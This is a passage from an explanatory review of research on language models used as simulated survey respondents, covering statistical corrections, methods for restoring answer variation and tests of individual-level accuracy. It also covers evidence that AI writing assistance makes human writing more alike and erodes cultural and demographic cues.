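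The model's bias cancels out because it affects both of the model's averages. If every prediction were 30 points higher, the estimate would still be 50. Researchers choose the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so when the model's predictions are unrelated to people's answers, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to 52. If a flattened model gives everyone the same answer, its two averages are equal and the correction is zero, so using the model doesn't bias the estimate or make it more precise.

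How much the predictions help depends on r, the correlation between the model's predictions and the answers of individual people. With n people and N extra predictions, and the best choice of λ, the estimate of an average is as precise as one from

n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (N + n))

people. If r is 0.35, the 100 residents and 10,000 predictions are worth about 114 residents. Adding millions more predictions would not raise that number noticeably. If r were 0.8, they would be worth about 273.

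The gains so far have been small. In a study of moral dilemmas, David Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, and the combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Another team that used 100 human answers from large surveys gained up to 14%. By the formula for an average, gains of this size correspond to an r of about 0.35. The much higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.95 in other studies can't be used here because they compare averages. Models are worse at predicting individuals, and Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that even "digital twins" don't yet reproduce the views of the people they imitate.

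Better models may not raise r very far. People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, and their view on one issue is often a poor guide to their view on another. Jessica Hullman writes in *Validating language models as study participants* that modest gains should not be surprising when behaviour is this noisy.

Researchers can make similar corrections to treatment effects. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several such methods make experiments more precise. They also provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and model predictions. The methods require that the people surveyed represent the population the profiles describe, or can be reweighted to represent it, and that the model was not trained on their answers.

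Researchers also need enough human participants to estimate the model's errors reliably. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has recruited that many would be just as happy to use the human answers alone. They think using the model as well is most likely to be worth the extra work when precision matters a lot and participants are expensive, as in trials of health interventions.

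## Methods for restoring variation in simulated answers

Correcting a model with a human sample leaves the model's own answers as narrow as before. Researchers have also tried to make simulated respondents vary as people do, with methods more ambitious than raising the temperature or replacing group labels with names. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates the aims of these methods into three levels. A simulation can match the item mean, which is the average human answer to a question. It can also match the distribution, so that its answers have the same spread and shape as people's. Or it can match each person, so that someone who is above average in reality is above average by the same amount in the simulation.

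In an invented example, three people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Simulation that matches only the average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Simulation that matches the average and the spread | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Simulation that also matches each person | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2.4 |

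Shuffling the answers in the last row among Ana, Ben and Carla can produce the row above it. The average and the standard deviation depend only on which answers occur, so shuffling can't change them. But the correlation between real and simulated answers falls from 1 to −0.5, because the answers are now assigned to the wrong people.

This matters even to a researcher who isn't studying individuals like Ana. If people like Ana are mostly Democrats and people like Carla mostly Republicans, shuffling answers across the whole sample erases the difference between the parties and any connection between this question and others. A simulation that matches only the spread of each answer can't show which groups disagree or which opinions go together.

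Most researchers have not tested whether simulated answers vary the way people's answers do. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. The researchers checked nothing beyond averages in 35 of them and also checked distributions in 11. They compared the simulation with each participant's answers to several questions in only six.

### Backstories from real respondents

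The best-known method gives the model a description of a real person. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote first-person backstories for thousands of participants in American surveys and had GPT-3, which had not gone through alignment tuning, continue them. A backstory might say that the speaker is a conservative white man and a strong Republican, then begin a sentence about how he voted.

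The researchers took the backstories from a representative survey because the people who write online are not representative. The estimated vote is then

share voting for a candidate = sum over backstories of (backstory's share of the population × probability of that vote given the backstory).

The survey supplies the first number in each product, and GPT-3 supplies the second. The survey's weights correct for any overrepresentation of some people in the training text, but only if GPT-3's probabilities are right for each backstory. Argyle and colleagues call this property algorithmic fidelity: the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in human groups. They propose four tests for it. Readers should be unable to tell the output from human answers, and they should be able to infer the backstory from it. The output should also follow naturally from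 the backstory and show the same relationships between traits, opinions and behaviour as human data.

GPT-3 did well on American politics. When it listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, readers thought people had written 61.2% of its lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists people did write. The table shows its results for presidential votes.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
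| Republican share of the vote in GPT-3's answers | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share among survey participants | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3's vote matched the participant's | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| The same, among independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's average was furthest off in 2020, the year it matched the most individuals, so matching individuals well doesn't guarantee an accurate average. It matched individuals mainly because the backstories included party and ideology, which largely determine how people vote. The match rate was 97% for strong partisans but little better than chance for independents.

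In a broader test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to 11 survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. The relationships between questions were about as strong as in the human data, but the researchers did not check whether the predictions matched individual participants' answers. Ahn and colleagues examined four attitude questions from this study and found that the typical standard deviation of GPT-3's answers was 99% of the human one. GPT-3's lack of alignment tuning may explain this, though four questions are limited evidence.

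Backstories worked less well outside politics. In *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), people and simulated participants talked about changing their behaviour. Many of the people described how retirement had affected their physical activity. The model repeated details from the backstories but did not add other likely experiences. Its simulated participants never mentioned retirement, even when their age and illnesses suggested that they would have retired.

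### Asking for several answers or a distribution

A researcher can also ask for variation within a single prompt. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that measured raters' preference for typical text, uses a prompt that asks for several answers and a probability for each. A model typically responds with a varied list, whereas it tends to give the most familiar answer when asked for only one.

*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of simulation research, reports that Nicole Meister and colleagues compared three ways to obtain a distribution of answers to survey questions. They read the probabilities that a model assigned to the options, had it write a series of individual answers, or had it state what proportion of people would choose each option. The stated proportions were the most accurate and the assigned probabilities the least, but none of the methods did well. Another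 team found that asking directly for a distribution was "wildly inaccurate" in its setting.

Asking an alignment-tuned model what share of people would give each answer can restore variation that is lost when the model is sampled one answer at a time. A tuned model may give the majority answer 92% of the time and still have learned from its training text that only 60% of people agree with that answer. If it states the shares as 60%, 30% and 10%, a researcher can draw a thousand simulated answers in those proportions and match the human distribution.

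But each simulated person then gets an answer at random, as in the shuffled row of the table. Asking for a separate distribution for each group restores the differences between groups only if the model estimates them correctly, and the studies by Rennard and Xypolopoulos and by Chen and colleagues found that it often does not.

### Untuned models with long life stories

If alignment tuning removes variety, researchers could use a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, describe a base model as a mixture of voices and a tuned one as a single helpful voice. When they tested how well both kinds of model predicted people's Reddit posts, the tuned models' perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was typically 50% to 100% higher.

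A base model needs a lot of text before it writes consistently as one speaker. Moon and colleagues therefore had base models answer questions from a long life-history interview, which produced an invented autobiography for each simulated person. Other models filtered out answers that were inconsistent or did not read like an interview. Moon and colleagues then matched the simulated people to real participants by demographic traits and had the simulated people play money games with supporters of either party.

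In one experiment, Democrats gave members of their own party 0.66 more on average than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65. Given a short list of demographic answers, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 produced gaps of 1.66 for Democrats and 0.26 for Republicans. Given long life stories, it produced gaps of 0.72 and 0.73. The life stories did not always help. In a trust game where Democrats' real gap was 2.11, the Mistral model's was 2.20 with a short biography and 1.49 with a long one.

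These results concern differences between averages, so they don't show that the simulated players varied as people do or resembled the participants they were matched to. The main comparison is between prompts for base models, so it supports using long life stories more than it supports avoiding alignment tuning. Anthis and colleagues describe the evidence on base models as mixed. A base model given a questionnaire may continue the text as if it were a web page or the appendix of a paper instead of answering the questions, and companies now rarely release base versions of their best models.

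### Training on surveys and experiments

Researchers can keep alignment tuning and then train the model further on human answers. This restored variety in a study by Skobelev and colleagues but reduced it in one by Zhang, Xu and Zhang. Joseph Suh and colleagues trained models on the distributions of answers given by groups of Americans, which penalizes a model for putting everyone in the same category.

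*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) extends this approach with more than 12 million published distributions from about 40 countries. The model receives the national distribution for a question and predicts how a group's answers differ from it. If it has learned nothing useful about the group, it returns the national distribution, which already contains a realistic amount of disagreement. Imam founded the company that sells the model.

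Error here means the share of a group's answers that would have to change for the prediction to be exact. Imam's model had an average error of 4.5% on 278 new questions, nearly all from familiar survey series. Using the national distribution for every group gave an error of 5.6%, and a simple statistical model that added each group's usual departure from that distribution gave 5.1%. Imam's model improved on the statistical model by less than one answer in a hundred. In a smaller test on new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model, when given the same information. All these methods start from a real national survey, so they can fill in missing groups but can't replace the survey.

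Other researchers have trained models on individual answers from experiments. The SocSci210 collection contains 2.9 million such answers from 210 social science experiments. Imam reports that training on it brought a model's answers 26% closer to the human distributions in experiments the model had not seen. Even so, Ahn and colleagues found that the typical standard deviation in unseen experiments was only 49% of the human one. On 28 outcomes, the model gave the same answer for every participant. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a larger project trained a model on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, and it predicted choices better than existing psychological models did.

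### Interviews with the people being simulated

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected detailed information about particular people, whereas the methods so far describe a kind of person. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on society and improvising follow-up questions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, completed a personality test, played economic games and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

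The researchers simulated each participant by putting the transcript in the prompt and telling the model to answer as that person. The first version of their study reported that these simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the figure was about 70% for simulations given only demographic information.

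Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and added measures of variation. When the model was given only demographics, the standard deviation of its simulated answers was 70% as large as in the human answers. With the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, it was 87% as large. The extra information also made the simulated opinions less artificially consistent. The average correlation between pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among people. In the experiments, the typical treatment effect fell from 8.2 to 4.9 times the human effect.

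The spread of answers and the relationships between them improved, but large errors remain. Three of the authors founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### Rewarding variety during training

Developers could also change what alignment tuning rewards. Solving the earlier tuning formula for the reward that would restore the human distribution gives

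reward for an answer = β × ln(share of people who give it ÷ share of the model's answers that give it).

Suppose people split 60/30/10 among three answers and a tuned model splits 92/6/2. The majority answer would get a small penalty and each minority answer a bonus, ideally until the model also split 60/30/10. A bonus for any answer that is merely different would keep pushing the model towards equal thirds, which would give the smallest group more than three times its true share. Rewarding variety can therefore restore the human distribution only if developers already know it, at least for the questions they train on.

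Anthis and colleagues suggest tuning models on data from more varied raters who judge answers by different criteria. But if developers combine the ratings into a single reward, they lose the disagreement between raters. To preserve it, they would have to keep a separate reward for each viewpoint or train the model to predict how ratings vary.

Anthis and colleagues also discuss adding variation directly to a model's internal calculations, for instance by shifting them in a direction associated with political conservatism. They recommend caution because some studies have found that such shifts have little effect or cause unwanted side effects. None of these proposals supplies information about a particular person, so at best they could match a distribution of answers.

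### Whether simulations can tell people apart

To test for matches with individuals, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into two parts:

answer = item mean + the person's deviation from the item mean.

The mean human answer to each item was subtracted from both the real and the simulated answers. The squared correlation between the remaining deviations is the share of people's deviations that the simulation explains. It is zero if the simulation does not help predict who differs from the average.

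They applied this test to four public datasets. These did not include the transcripts collected by Park and colleagues, which are not public. Two of the datasets are SocSci210 and the political survey used with GPT-3. The third comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), a survey in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four waves, taking about two and a half hours each. The fourth, known as the Megastudy, comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). People from the Twin-2K-500 survey took part in 19 new studies, and so did a "digital twin" of each person, built from their earlier answers.

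Ahn and colleagues also tested a comparison method that ignores who the person is. It predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers. Accuracy in the table runs from 0 to 100, but its definition differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| | Share of deviations explained by the model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean |
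|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Political survey with GPT-3 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210, unseen experiments | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

Predicting the item mean for every participant was more accurate than the model in all four datasets, even though it gives everyone the same answer. The models still captured some differences between individuals. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the Megastudy predictions among participants 10,000 times, the shuffled predictions never explained more than 0.036% of the variation, compared with 4.44% when each prediction stayed with its own person.

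The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the item mean comes from real answers to the same question, which a researcher simulating a new survey doesn't have. It shows how much accuracy is possible without any information about the person. Errors in a model's averages also lower its share of deviations explained, but removing these errors raised the Megastudy figure only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

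There is also a mathematical reason why the item mean is hard to beat. Suppose a simulation gets the item mean exactly right. Let k be the standard deviation of its answers as a fraction of the human one, and r the correlation between its answers and people's. Its average squared error, as a multiple of the human variance, is

1 + k² − 2kr.

Giving everyone the item mean makes k zero and the error 1. If r is 0.2 and k is 0.63, the typical spread in the Megastudy, the error is about 1.14. If r stays at 0.2 but the simulation varies as much as people do, k is 1 and the error rises to 1.6. At that spread, the simulation is more accurate than the item mean only if r exceeds 0.5. Scores based on absolute differences, like most of those in the table, penalize variation in a similar way. A researcher who picks the simulation that predicts individuals most accurately may therefore pick the one that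 varies least.

### How much of the difference between people is noise

Noise in people's answers appears to account for only part of what the models fail to explain. If people answer carelessly or change their minds from week to week, no amount of information could predict the resulting deviations. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers to estimate how much of the variation in deviations was stable. They estimated that 61.2% was stable and the rest was noise, so no predictor could explain more than 61.2%. The model explained 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum.

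Of the stable part, 6.4 percentage points come from some people tending to choose higher numbers than others on most questions. The other 54.8 points are specific to the question. For example, someone might support a carbon tax more than most people do but be less willing than most to lend money to a friend. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific variation, while the model recovered about 10%, so most of what the model missed was a lasting difference between people.

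More information about each person helped only a little. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the deviations with no description of the person, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record of earlier answers, which runs to about 128,000 characters. The ordinary accuracy score barely changed. Peng and colleagues report accuracies of 0.734, 0.746 and 0.748 for the same three prompts, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained less of the deviations than GPT-4.1.

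The records contained more information than the language model used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical model, to the same records and to other participants' answers to the target question. It explained 9.0% of the deviations in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. The regression had an advantage over the language model, which never saw anyone's answers to the target question. But it still fell far below the ceiling, so the records probably lack most of what determines a particular answer.

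### Restoring the spread without the people

Fine-tuning can bring the overall spread of simulated answers closer to the human spread while recovering less of the question-specific variation. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and then tested it on the new studies. The typical standard deviation rose from 63% of the human one to 93%, but the question-specific variation that the model recovered fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71. The item means also became less accurate, with the average error growing from 8.6 points to 20.3 on a 100-point scale. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning reduced recovery of question-specific variation from 5.67 points to 0.52.

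A rough calculation suggests what happened in the Megastudy. If fine-tuning had only added variation unrelated to people's real answers, the recovered share would have shrunk by the ratio of the old variance to the new:

4.31 × (0.63 ÷ 0.93)² ≈ 2.0.

This is close to the 1.71 that Ahn and colleagues found. The added variation seems to have been mostly noise, which made the sample look realistic but made participants harder to tell apart.

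Fine-tuning works better when the test questions were in the training data. A model trained on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments explained 7.57% of the deviations in those experiments but only 0.73% in the 40 left out of its training. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.77% in those 40. Park and colleagues had more success because they trained a model on other participants' answers to the same questions they wanted to predict. When the model was given interviews and survey answers, this training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. The method requires a large human sample for every question, so it can fill in missing answers but can't simulate a new survey.

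### What the 85% figure means

The 85% for interview-based simulations is their accuracy relative to people's own consistency, which is set at 100%. It is not the share of answers the simulations got right, and zero is not a realistic starting point for it. Park and colleagues' newer figures show how such a ratio behaves. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

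| | Answers that match the participant's | As a share of participants' own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

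Always giving the most common answer, without using the interviews, would score about 75% on the scale that produced the 85%. The comparison is approximate because the original study used a different model, but most of the 85% must come from knowing what people in general say. The same is true of Twin-2K-500, which reported that its simulations were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the model scored 89.0%, while using the average answer to each question scored 92.6%.

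The table also gives a reason not to dismiss the interviews, which closed half the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, while demographics closed almost none. In a further check on 200 participants, simulations from demographics agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the real person (61%). With interviews and survey answers, they agreed more often with the real person (73% and 64%). By this measure, these simulations did distinguish individuals, so they were more successful than most of those Ahn and colleagues tested. Part of the advantage may come from a newer model, and exact matches are not directly comparable with explained deviations.

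### Where personal information helped

A persona's content seems to matter more than its length. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variation on ten questions about people's own support for policies, but 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task, although people's stable differences were about equally large in both sets. Political party, ideology and earlier opinions help predict support for a policy, but a personality test may reveal nothing about how someone will respond to an unusual scenario.

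The interviews fit this explanation. They contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

In the money games, where participants decided how much to share with or entrust to strangers, the interviews did not improve the model's predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices were fairly stable, changing by an average of 0.21 after two weeks, so there were individual differences to predict. Participants had described their lives and values at length, but the model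 could not work out from this how generous they would be. Its predictions were all too close to the choice that earned the most money.

A researcher who wants to simulate particular people has to ask them about something close to the topic of the simulation. Park and colleagues note that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting how people exercise. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, which they think makes sense when many later questions will draw on the same material.

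## Whether people who write with models become more alike

Simulated respondents mainly affect researchers and the companies that buy their results, but many more people use models to help them write. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), over a billion people use language models, most often for help with writing. When a model revises or completes someone's sentences, it may remove signs of the writer's age, politics or country. Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student in social psychology, says in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* that "when millions of people use AI to draft messages, those differences start to disappear."

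### Texts that a model rewrites

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question. It combines three studies of seven collections, with over 880,000 texts in total. Nearly 780,000 of these were used to compare writing before and after ChatGPT's release. But the main result comes from an experiment on 2,000 texts, in which rewriting by a model reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

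For the experiment, the researchers chose 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written before ChatGPT existed. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them under 12 instructions, such as to rephrase the text, correct its grammar or make it more formal. Each text's complexity score was the average of five measures, including how varied its vocabulary was and how far apart grammatically linked words were.

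The scores usually became more alike. The variance fell most in the Reddit stories that Llama rephrased, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, an increase that was statistically significant in one of the study's two tests.

A 21% to 50% cut in variance shrinks the standard deviation by 11% to 29%, so most of the variation survives. By contrast, the variance of GPT-3.5's repeated answers to the moral questionnaire was at least 43 times smaller than that of people's answers. When an assistant revises someone's writing, as ChatGPT did with scientific abstracts for Xie and Xie, it starts from a text that already differs from other people's.

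Sourati and colleagues conclude that models change a text's style but keep its content. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, reports that 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to their originals. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of texts themselves and rated nearly all very similar. However, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to edit only the grammar. Both findings can be true, because small changes to each text could still make a large collection more alike if they all went in the same direction.

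The experiment shows what models do to texts when nobody intervenes. Real writers can reject a revision or ask for another, so it is useful to compare what people published before and after ChatGPT appeared. Sourati and colleagues calculated the monthly variance of complexity in Reddit stories, local news articles and paper abstracts from 2018 onward, and found that it dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared. On Reddit and in the abstracts, the amount of apparently AI-written text helped to predict later declines in variance. In local news the decline was weaker, and AI use did not help to predict it.

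These trends are weaker evidence about causes. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and the people who write Reddit stories or scientific papers may also have changed. The program that detected AI-written text measures how predictable the words are, which is related to some of the complexity measures. Sourati and colleagues reply that they were predicting the spread of complexity, not its level. The experiment makes it plausible that models contributed to the decline, but it can't show how much.

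### Cues about who wrote a text

In their second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting hides an author's traits. They studied gender, age and party in speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, personality in student essays, empathy in reactions to news stories, and moral values in Facebook posts. They trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) to recognize these traits in the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten ones. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of the classifiers' advantage over guessing that was lost on the rewritten texts.

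| | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Age (four groups) | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

The average drop was only about six points, but the classifiers were not much better than guessing before the rewriting. Rewriting removed between a third and a half of what they could detect for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

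Rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to identify authors as older, male, Democratic and strongly concerned with morality, and as less empathetic and less extraverted. The shifts were largest for party and age. Many speeches by Republicans looked like speeches by Democrats after a model had rewritten them.

These results probably overstate how much information disappeared, because the classifiers were trained only on human writing. Suppose older politicians speak more formally and a model makes every speech more formal. The classifier will then label too many speakers as old, even if the rewritten speeches still differ by age in ways it could learn to recognize. The results are still a warning to psychologists and employers who infer traits from writing, because their existing tools were also trained on human texts.

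The third study looked at particular words. In the original texts, for example, men used fewer words for negative emotions than women, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Rewriting reduced this difference to 0.09. The correlation between a speaker's age and use of words about the future weakened from −0.09 to −0.04. Other associations remained, including those between neuroticism and negative emotion, and between religious words and a concern with moral purity.

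Some of the cues that Sourati and colleagues describe as lost barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. The researchers counted both cues as lost because the correlations were no longer statistically significant. The two surviving correlations started out stronger, at about 0.2, so they could fall further and still be significant. Models do seem to weaken some cues more than others, but the difference is smaller than a list of which cues stayed significant would suggest.

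### Indian writers with American suggestions

Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite finished texts, with no writer involved. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied people as they wrote. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives, and randomly gave some of them suggestions from GPT-4o. The participants wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. When a writer with suggestions paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, which the writer could accept by pressing a key.

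The suggestions supplied about 53% of the Indians' final text and 42% of the Americans'. The similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Essays from the same country also became more alike, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans).

To find out which group's writing had shifted toward the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions moved Indians' essays toward Americans' unassisted writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' essays toward Indians' (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the researchers did not report a test of the difference between them.

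This pattern can arise without either group imitating the other. Suppose Indian essays average 0 on a scale of style, American essays average 10, and the model's suggestions are at 8. If the suggestions make up half of every essay, the Indian average moves to 4 and the American average to 9. Both move toward the model's style, but the Indian average moves four times as far because the model's style is closer to the American one.

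In this example, the differences between writers from the same country would also halve, so a classifier could tell the two countries apart as easily as before. In the experiment, however, accuracy fell from 90.6% for essays written without suggestions to 83.5% for essays written with them. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each set, which avoids applying a classifier to unfamiliar text. On the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, where always naming the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o reduced the differences between the countries more than those within them, though each classifier had fewer than 300 essays to learn from.

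The emails were not about food or festivals, so the change went beyond swapping Indian subjects for Western ones. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain it either, because the suggestions did not reduce grammatical errors any more for Indians than for Americans. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) does note that programs that change a text's style often treat nonstandard varieties of English as faults to correct. The suggestions also made the Indians' vocabulary more varied, until it matched the Americans', so a writer can use a wider range of words and still become more like everyone else.

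The content of the essays changed too. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another who had suggestions mentioned lamps and fireworks but no goddess, and wrote of family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". One unassisted essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Three Indians with suggestions chose sushi, and none without them did. Among the Indians, 54% of those without suggestions wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those with them. There were only 24 Indians in one condition and 36 in the other, so these differences in choices could easily be due to chance.

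### Better stories that resemble each other

The increases in similarity that Agarwal and colleagues found are close to the average for this kind of research. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies that compared ideas, stories or images produced by people working with AI and people working alone. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a random score from the assisted work would be higher than one from the unassisted work about 59% of the time.

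The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for an object. It also appeared outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. But *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this part of the analysis used few studies. Most of the research measured how similar people's ideas were, so the pooled figure doesn't show whether signs of group or culture disappeared.

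In one of the clearest experiments, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked people to write short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. After the researchers excluded writers who were supposed to work alone but admitted using AI, 600 other people evaluated the remaining 293 stories. Evaluators found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the benefit was greatest for less creative writers. But these stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone.

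Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which a choice that benefits each person leaves the group worse off. A writer who uses the model gets a better story, but everyone who reads many stories gets less variety. The researchers add in the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* that writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have a reason to use it more, which could reduce variety further.

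College admissions essays seem to have changed in a similar way. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas, and raters still judged them more creative. Three controlled experiments showed that using AI can cause this combination. The trends were strongest among minoritized applicants, whose essays might otherwise have added perspectives that admissions offices seldom see.

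### Reasons the loss might stay small

The pooled effect across 19 studies is small. De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that subtle effects may matter when so many people use similar systems. But their measure already compares people with each other. If everyone used a model and the effect stayed the same, writing would become slightly more alike across the whole population, but adding users would not make each pair of texts any more similar. The loss of variety would have to build up over time to become large. De Rooij and Biskjaer found some evidence, from few studies, that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI.

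The pooled effect is also an average, and some groups may lose more variation than others. The admissions essays suggest that minoritized applicants lose more, and Indian writers' text changed more than Americans' did. A small average effect is therefore only weak evidence that cultural differences are preserved.

People might also react by developing a distinctive style, and some have good reason to. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The availability of AI improved essays, particularly those of international applicants. But the programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than otherwise similar applicants who had not used AI. Applicants who learn this may decide to write their essays themselves.

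There is little direct evidence about whether people react this way. *Nonslop* (2026) points out that most studies of assisted writing implicitly reward people for accepting suggestions, which makes resistance hard to observe. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) says it is the first study to vary people's incentives when they create with AI, including incentives for diversity. Earlier experiments therefore provide little evidence about writers who are trying to stand out.

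The available results suggest that writers often resist a model's influence only partly. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment ignored or rejected nearly 88% of the suggestions they saw. Indian participants also changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their essays, but their essays still became more like Americans'. College applicants have a reason to be distinctive, yet their ideas became more alike after ChatGPT appeared.

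People may also pick up a model's language without noticing. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common than they estimate they would have been without it. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words. These findings are clearer evidence of influence than of lost variety. If the share of speakers who say "delve" rises from 1% to 20%, speakers differ more than before in whether they use the word, and they become more alike only if most of them adopt it.

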